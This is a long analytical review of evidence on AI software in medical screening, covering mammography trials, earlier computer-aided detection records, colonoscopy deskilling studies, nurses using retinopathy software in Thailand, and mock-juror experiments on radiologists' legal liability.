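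Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference. Vara's viewer put a "normal" tag in the worklist beside examinations that the software rated highly unsuspicious, about 57% of the total. For the 1.5% that the software rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert only if the radiologist called the examination normal. The alert outlined the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert, and radiologists never saw a numerical score.

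| Examinations in the AI group (260,739 in all) | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Alerts therefore appeared on fewer than one examination in 100, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the recalls that began with an accepted alert, 38% ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

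These 204 cancers are better understood as an upper limit on the number found because of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which may be too strong, because for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. The other could have found the same examination suspicious, which would have sent it to the conference without any alert.

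In theory, holding back the warning helps because the reader searches the whole image before learning where the software found something. A missing mark then can't cut the search short, as one seems to have done for the British readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The alert can only lead a reader to change a "normal" to a "suspicious", not the reverse. Pesapane and colleagues found that readers who had already answered still gave up correct answers for wrong ones, so the delay does not protect against false alarms. In PRAIM, the conference protected against them by dismissing half of the alerts that radiologists had accepted.

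Radiologists who know that an alert will catch their mistakes may search less carefully, but PRAIM did not measure this. Radiologists in the study also rejected 1,156 alerts, and some of the women concerned may have had cancers that will appear as interval cancers or at the next screen. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

### The cost of a "normal" tag

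The tag works differently, because readers see it before they open the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may trigger automation bias, making readers less likely to recall a woman whose mammogram the software has classified as normal.

The study's counts allow a rough check on whether the normal tag led radiologists to miss cancers. The software also rated the control group's examinations, without displaying the result. Among the examinations it rated normal, radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers in 107,164 women, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the viewer with the tag, they found 20 in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36, so they may have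 missed about 16 cancers because of the tag.

With so few cancers, the gap is barely larger than chance would explain. Radiologists also chose which examinations to read in which viewer, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. If the loss is real, it shows automation bias in a working programme, but it is small compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts. The tag did not clearly spare healthy women from recall either. Before adjustment, 1.2% of the women whom the software rated normal were recalled in the AI group and 1.1% in the control group.

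### Readers who choose when to use the software

PRAIM did not assign women to groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist submitted the report from Vara's viewer, and radiologists could choose whether to use the viewer for each examination after seeing its tag in the worklist. Some read all the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because, for much of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and its annotations did not display well in conferences where colleagues used other software.

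This behaviour left the control group with a higher share of difficult examinations. The software rated 59.4% of examinations normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. A simple comparison would have mixed the effect of the software with the effect of reading easier cases, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis.

They replaced it with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its readers would use Vara's viewer, given whether the software had rated the examination normal. They then gave more weight to examinations that had been less likely to end up in their group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9, so the two groups balance at a total weight of 9 each. Readers who always or never used the viewer contribute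 almost nothing to the comparison.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). The adjustment more than doubles the advantage in detection. It also changes the AI group's recall rate from 16% higher to slightly lower, presumably because the radiologists who recalled the most women also used the viewer more. The finding that the software did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment.

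Eisemann and colleagues ran several tests of the model, including a placebo analysis, in which a sound model should find no effect. The analysis found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, which rules out a large bias but not a moderate one. The model also treated all examinations without a "normal" rating alike. The software rated 3.7% of these examinations highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If that difference persisted after weighting, the AI group would have had slightly more cancers to find.

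PRAIM's extra cancers also differed in type from MASAI's. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM, which so far has no results on interval cancers to weigh against it.

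### When arbiters overrule the software

When software replaces the second reader in a screening programme, a suspicious finding by the software alone leads to arbitration, not recall. The software's contribution then depends on whether the arbiters accept its findings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using Google's mammography system on past examinations of 50,000 women from two London services. Google employed some of the researchers.

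After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. The human arm used both readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, the software's decision replaced the second reader's. One service sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. Each pair looked at the current and earlier mammograms, then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes drawn by the software, and agreed on a decision. The display showed no scores for the boxes or the whole examination.

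The researchers counted any cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screen three years later. Many of these would have been invisible or very faint at the original screen, so sensitivity after arbitration was only 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. Specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm was non-inferior on both measures.

| Share of cancers sent for recall | AI arm, before → after arbitration | Human arm, before → after arbitration |
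|---|---|---|
| 352 cancers found at the original screen | 99.1% → 92.3% | 100% → 92.6% |
| 136 interval cancers | 32.4% → 8.8% | 15.4% → 5.9% |
| 235 cancers found at the next screen | 34.0% → 8.1% | 12.8% → 5.5% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged more than twice as many interval and next-round cancers as the human arm, but human arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage. The arbiters overruled the software on 93 cancers it had recalled, including 28 interval cancers and 52 found at the next screen. Based on the published sensitivities, the software had recalled about 105 cancers of these two types, so the arbiters rejected roughly three-quarters of them. They also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls, or 74%. For cancers that the programme had originally missed, the arbiters were therefore no better than chance at distinguishing the software's correct recalls from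 its false ones.

The clinicians were not necessarily wrong to overrule the software. Accepting every recall they overruled would have recalled 93 more women with cancer, but also 2,307 more healthy women. That is about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer, compared with the programme's usual four or five. Some of the 93 cancers would still have been missed. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had marked the cancer's position, the software's boxes were in the wrong place. In another 20, it had boxed the cancer but also other areas. The clearest missed opportunities were the 24 women for whom the software had boxed only the cancer.

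The arbiters could consult earlier mammograms, which the software did not use. These were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all those arbitrated in the AI arm. A suspicious area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so a reader can reasonably dismiss a box after comparing the images, though the comparison sometimes misleads. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said that they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options.

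These results are a reason to be cautious about simulations. Kelly and colleagues, who evaluated the same system at five services including these two, estimated from past decisions that replacing the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. When people arbitrated, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups of women differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the simulated gain seems to depend on arbiters accepting findings that real arbiters reject. The London readers tended to reject the software's findings, whereas the danger in the Victorian simulation was that arbiters would defer to it too much.

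The software would also save less than half of the reading time. It halved the number of initial readings among the women it could process, but it could not process 8.7% of examinations, which two people would still have to read. Arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at one service and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two services.

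Warren and colleagues suggest displaying a confidence score for each box, naming the type of lesion, reducing false boxes and training the software to use earlier mammograms. The scores could help arbiters separate the 24 clear cases from thousands of false alarms, but only if the boxes on those cases scored higher than the others, and the researchers did not report whether they did.

The arbiters also knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's care. But readers in the GEMINI study, whose decisions did determine recalls, were just as willing to dismiss the software's findings. The software flagged 1,345 women, 12.4% of the total, for an additional review by senior readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the readers recalled only 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the flagged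 cases after looking at earlier mammograms.

| | PRAIM alerts | GEMINI additional reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Shown per 1,000 women | 9 | 124 |
| Led to a recall | 24% | 4% |
| Led to a cancer diagnosis | 9% | 0.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The two studies found similar numbers of cancers this way, although GEMINI's readers reviewed about 14 times as many warnings. A stricter threshold in GEMINI would have cut reviews from 1,345 to 896 and lost one of the 11 cancers. Readers acted on warnings much more often when the warnings were more often right, as they should, so a low acceptance rate shouldn't be treated as proof of automation neglect. Nobody can say whether GEMINI's readers dismissed too many warnings without knowing how many of the women concerned had cancer.

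### What trials and reader studies can each measure

MASAI could count interval cancers, which reader studies cannot do because they use images whose outcomes are already known. Its readers also saw cancers and software errors as rarely as they do in ordinary work, over many months, and their mistakes had consequences for patients. If automation bias had caused many additional missed cancers, some of them should have appeared as interval cancers in the AI arm. The result excludes an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%, whatever the cause.

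A trial provides much less evidence about what happens when the software is wrong. If the Norwegian shares applied to MASAI, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI arm scored below 10. Single readers found about 44 more cancers with such scores. Nobody knows how many of the 45 the same radiologists would have noticed without seeing the score, or how many a second radiologist would have caught. Taib and colleagues could measure this kind of loss with only 14 cancers because every reader also read the same images without software. MASAI's better overall result is compatible with a real loss on those 45 cancers, since the effect on overall sensitivity is the loss multiplied by the share of cancers the software misses.

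Reader studies can also change one detail at a time. Sayres and colleagues compared a histogram with and without a heatmap on the same eyes. Comparing those displays in a screening programme might take hundreds of thousands of women, and the software would probably change in the meantime. PRAIM's software had ten updates during the study, three of which changed the underlying models.

PRAIM collected some of the same evidence as an experiment within a working screening programme. Its alert log recorded each radiologist's first decision, the software's warning and the final decision. Adding a random element would show how much the alerts change decisions. For example, the programme could withhold a small random share of alerts from the first reader and send those examinations straight to the conference, so that no woman would be deprived of the software's finding.

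Newer trials may better separate the effect of showing radiologists the AI's output from the effect of using it to sort mammograms. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) describes an American trial that will compare cancer detection and recall rates with and without AI assistance. Because one radiologist usually reads alone in the United States, a trial there can add the software's output without removing a reader. The British government has announced the launch of EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening, but in March 2026 Warren and colleagues still listed it as upcoming. They hoped that its organisers would use the London findings on arbitration.

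## Records and observation of routine use

MASAI followed women in one country for a few years, under a trial protocol. Records of ordinary care can cover hundreds of thousands of examinations at many clinics, interpreted by readers who may have used the software for years. They also reflect how rare disease is in practice. But the software isn't assigned at random, so if clinics with it find more disease than clinics without it, the difference may come from their patients, staff or equipment rather than the software. Comparing the same clinic before and after it adopts the software removes some of these differences, but other changes over the same period can still distort the result.

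### An earlier generation of mammography software

The largest body of records concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), the older mammography software that Alberdi and colleagues tested. The FDA approved it in 1998, and some early experiments were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 past mammograms, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. With the software, they also recalled more of the women who did not have cancer (23.9% compared with 16.9%). In a programme screening 10,000 women, that increase would mean about 700 more false alarms.

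American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) software quickly once it became profitable to use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

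*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities. According to NEJM Clinician, these covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection during the study. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 300 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. Sensitivity rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*.

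A year later, another American group reached the opposite conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports the group's finding that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Only seven facilities in Fenton and colleagues' study had adopted CAD, and their radiologists were still learning to use the software, so the study's result might have reflected early difficulties with it.

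Lehman and colleagues tested that possibility with 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD for 495,818 of them. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
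| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The most worrying figure comes from the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, because comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). However, they read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, those would include about 230 cancers, so the gap in sensitivity amounts to roughly 15 cancers. These radiologists also used CAD at some sites and not at others, and the sites may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues advise caution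 about this comparison.

### Why the marks did not help

Part of the explanation is that the software was weak. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, it marked the cancer in only 16 of 31 cases, and it put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. It was better at calcifications than at soft tissue, marking both calcium clusters at cancer sites but only 16 of 41 opacities. Ductal carcinoma in situ often shows up as calcifications, which may be why American radiologists found more of it with CAD but no more invasive cancers.

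The false marks also made the true ones hard to use. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic claim for CAD, a 20% rise in sensitivity. CAD would then help detect about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In PRAIM, by contrast, the software rated fewer than 4,000 examinations highly suspicious, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed its alerts.

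Radiologists who act on some of the false marks will recall more healthy women, as happened at the seven facilities in the earlier study. If they learn to dismiss nearly all marks, they avoid these recalls but lose most of the benefit of CAD. Dismissing most marks fits the later records, in which specificity was almost the same with and without CAD.

Weak software and false marks can explain why sensitivity did not rise, but they do not easily explain a fall. A radiologist who ignored every mark would do as well as one who had no software. For sensitivity to fall, the software must have changed how radiologists searched or judged the areas it left unmarked, or taken up time they would have spent on those areas. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report visible lesions without calcifications if CAD had not marked them, and Alberdi and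 colleagues' 2004 experiment is consistent with that finding. But Lehman and colleagues also cite a reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. Reliance on the marks is therefore a plausible cause of the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists, if that difference is real.

These results are a poor guide to the accuracy of current software, which makes far fewer false marks at the thresholds PRAIM used and has done well in a randomised trial. Its scores also let readers tell a strong warning from a weak one. However, radiologists in the United States still usually read alone, whereas MASAI and PRAIM took place in European programmes with double reading. Their good results do not show whether a single reader in the United States will do better with newer software than with CAD.

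Experiments first showed higher sensitivity with CAD, and reimbursement then encouraged clinics to buy the software. Large sets of records showed no benefit only after most clinics had bought it. By 2015, CAD was costing more than $400 million a year in the United States. Fenton responded to the new results with a commentary, which The Hospitalist published in adapted form as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

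### Loss of unaided skill

Years of working with software might also make clinicians worse at working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (the endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software draws boxes around suspected growths on the live video but shows no severity grade, so this evidence is about reliance on software in general, not how clinicians interpret grades or scores.

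Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction to give endoscopists time to get used to the software.

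| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points in unaided detection (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), so the endoscopists may have found fewer of mainly the less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

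The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance. If endoscopists had only lost unaided skill and the software had fully made up for it, detection on "on" days should have been at least as high as before. Across "on" and "off" days combined, the rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. Either the endoscopists' own detection fell so much that the software only partly restored it, or something else lowered detection on all days.

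An obvious candidate for the second possibility is the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the "after" period. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of similar length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. Busier endoscopists may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the records did not include inspection time. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

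The word "deskilling" may also be misleading even if the software caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain their result, because experienced endoscopists' skills should not change much in a few months. For the same reason, the endoscopists are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They probably searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a box. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had the software. Gommers and colleagues similarly found that radiologists looked at less of the breast when software marked suspicious regions. A lapse in attention might be quicker to reverse than a loss of ability.

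In one of several replies the journal published in December 2025, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who hand part of a task to reliable software may use their attention better elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills staff need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without the software and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori responded that their study generated a hypothesis rather than a definitive answer.

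### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software, and counted how often each endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

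| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced endoscopists. Neither group performed significantly worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, if the two measures of detection are comparable.

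The Norwegian and Polish results may differ because the Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish endoscopists may have missed mostly small adenomas. The inexperienced endoscopists also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any effect on unaided work might be strongest during alternation and fade once endoscopists stop using the software.

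Results from a Japanese hospital count against that suggestion. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a hospital that had installed software in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without software did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates. However, endoscopists could have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have masked some harm from the software.

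A letter from February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same Japanese data, suggesting that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the software as with it, and also more large adenomas. But if the two groups of patients had equally many cancers, endoscopists using the software must have missed more than half of them. That would be very surprising, because invasive cancers are usually much easier to see than small polyps. A difference between the patients seems more likely, even though the researchers had matched the groups on recorded characteristics.

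The largest of these studies, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), measured the overall effect of making the software available to American veterans' hospitals in random order. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. The random order makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the Polish comparison. The result suggests that, while the software was available, its benefit outweighed any harm to endoscopists' own vigilance. The study did not measure how the same endoscopists would perform if they lost the software, and Dominitz and colleagues describe deskilling as undetermined.

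The later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but none repeats the Polish design with patients assigned at random. A screening programme that reads every image with software would not detect such a loss from its ordinary records, because they would contain no unaided readings for comparison. To detect it, the programme would have to withhold the software's output for some images or test its readers on past images without it.

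### Nurses and automatic referrals in Thailand

Observation can show problems that accuracy figures leave out. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out the company's software for diabetic eye disease. Previously, nurses had sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, whose answer could take weeks. The software could give them a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

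The main difficulty was that the software rejected many images as too poor to grade. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong grades, but many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see an eye specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Nurses found this frustrating, particularly when they thought they could read the rejected image themselves.

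A nurse who disagreed with the software in such a case had little freedom to act on her own judgement, because the rule required a referral whenever the software gave no grade. Some nurses instead discouraged patients from taking part, knowing how hard the journey could be. The researchers later changed the rule so that a specialist reviewed ungradable images before anyone decided on a referral. Nurses' willingness to use the software thus depended on the burden its output could place on patients as well as on how much they trusted it. The study dates from 2018 and 2019, so its share of rejected images is weak evidence about current products. Any programme that refers patients automatically still has to decide what to do with images the software cannot grade.

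A programme can count how often staff overrule a grade, but the count does not show whether they were right, as with the warnings that GEMINI's readers dismissed. Suppose software refers 150 of 1,000 patients and nurses cancel 30 of those referrals. The override rate is 20% whether all 30 patients are healthy and avoid an unnecessary journey, or six of them have disease that needs treatment and wait longer for it.

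These cases often cannot be distinguished from ordinary records, because a patient whose referral a nurse cancels does not see the specialist who would make the diagnosis. Neither does a patient whom the software clears and the nurse does not question. To judge the overrides, a programme would need a specialist to grade the photographs of all 30 patients without seeing the software's grade or the nurse's decision. It would also need to check a random sample of cases in which the nurse and the software agreed, since they may both be wrong in cases where there was no override.

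## What readers say, what they could be blamed for, and what the rules require

Override counts show how often readers reject a result, but not why. Interviews can supply reasons, as they did with the Thai nurses, although people may not know what influenced them. Readers may also be considering how dismissing a warning would look in court, or what the law and their professional societies expect of them.

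### Three departments with unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists at work, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI system, and none of the systems explained its results. One circled possible nodules on chest CT scans, one marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and one estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand.

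The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the software's result. In all three departments, the two usually differed. On CT scans and mammograms, this was mostly because the software had marked extra areas.

The chest radiologists investigated these differences by zooming in on the marked area, scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. One radiologist was puzzled by three marks on areas he had not reported. After checking them, he added two to his findings and rejected the third. When another was told that the software was down, she went back through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without it.

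The breast radiologists usually glanced at the software's marks and dismissed them. Each typically assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. One described the software as "actually just another step for me to do".

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the chest radiologists' greater use of the software to this habit of investigating its results. The habit may depend on the images, since a CT scan offers more ways to check a mark than a mammogram does. The marks also suited the chest radiologists' main difficulty, which was finding every nodule. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality they could already see was malignant, and a mark without a score is little help with that. Because the researchers studied only one department of each kind, they cannot separate these explanations from differences in workload or in the software's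 accuracy. They also lacked long-term outcomes, so they could not tell whether patients were better off when radiologists ignored the marks.

The bone-age software is the closest of the three to a severity grade because it gave one figure for the whole image, which it entered directly into the draft report. In published tests, its classification of images as "normal" or "abnormal" had matched radiologists' in over 95% of cases, but at this hospital its bone age roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third. These results are compatible because two estimates a year apart may both fall within the normal range.

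Radiologists who disagreed with the software's bone age estimate had little to check it against. They gave different weights to the fingers and the wrist, and could not tell which bones the software had relied on. Some wondered whether they or the software had made the mistake. A retinal grade is easier to question because it refers to visible lesions.

### Why readers' accounts are weak evidence of reliance

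One American breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that if an area looked concerning, a normal result from the software could not justify skipping the biopsy. In an experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, however, Swedish radiologists often cleared women they had first found suspicious. This doesn't prove the American radiologist wrong, because the experiment involved different people and different software, and the decisions had no consequences for patients. But it shows why researchers should measure radiologists' reliance on software as well as ask about it.

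Some kinds of reliance are also hard for readers to notice. A reader can remember accepting a prompt, but may not notice searching a little less carefully because there was no prompt. And a reader who agrees with the software after seeing its result cannot know what they would have decided without it.

Readers may also say they distrust advice that still affects them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which physicians rated the same chest X-ray information as less reliable when it seemed to come from AI than from an expert. Yet in the similar experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from an expert. A survey of the physicians' opinions alone would have made AI advice seem less of a risk.

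General questions about trust are no easier to interpret. Most readers in the London arbitration study said they "somewhat trusted" the software, although they had rejected most of its correct recalls of cancers the screening programme had originally missed. Readers who had accepted most of those recalls could have given the same answer.

The experiment by Tang and colleagues showed that readers' stated preferences are also a poor guide to which display works best. These preferences still matter to a programme because readers may refuse to use a display they dislike.

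Surveys are better evidence of what readers worry about. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in the profession, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, named by over 52%. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41% expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

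### Mock jurors and the missed finding

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how potential jurors might judge a radiologist who disagreed with software. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants considered two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

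| Information about the missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate was given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had found it. The false omission rate is the share of images cleared by the software that contain the abnormality. Knowing this rate may have helped participants see that the software can miss abnormalities and that some bleeds are hard to find.

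AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling people the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI result. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

In screening, error rates could be a strong defence for a reader who dismissed a warning. A juror who knew that most women with high scores do not have cancer might accept that a careful reader could dismiss one. But a juror might also think that a score that high was too risky to dismiss, and the brain-bleed case cannot show which view would prevail.

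The team's second experiment tested whether the order of reading matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's result visible, or twice, first without the result and then with it.

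Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after one read and 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The second figure is close to the 56% in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI, so reading the scan without AI first may remove most of the extra blame. The experiment cannot show whether participants valued the independent first opinion or the extra effort of a second read.

This legal protection does not necessarily lead to better decisions, since the readers tested by Pesapane and colleagues often changed a correct first answer to follow wrong advice. A recorded first answer could also count against a reader. If a reader called a mammogram suspicious and then changed the answer to "normal" after seeing a low score, a jury could see from the record that the reader had noticed the cancer, and might find that harder to forgive than a simple miss.

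Real trials may also turn out differently because jurors hear from expert witnesses, discuss the case together, and may have to decide other questions, such as whether the mistake caused the harm. AJMC (2026) notes that the second experiment may not predict real-world outcomes and did not test whether two reads help when the AI also misses the abnormality. Public attitudes could also change. In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Bernstein said that people's perception of AI, and its effect on liability, is "evolving quickly along with the technology".

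### How a stored score could increase recalls

Some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a woman later develops cancer, her lawyer may be able to show that the software marked the area and the reader dismissed it. A reader who recalls a healthy woman puts her through unnecessary tests and worry, but the score supports the reader's decision. The mock-juror experiments did not include a lawsuit over an unnecessary recall.

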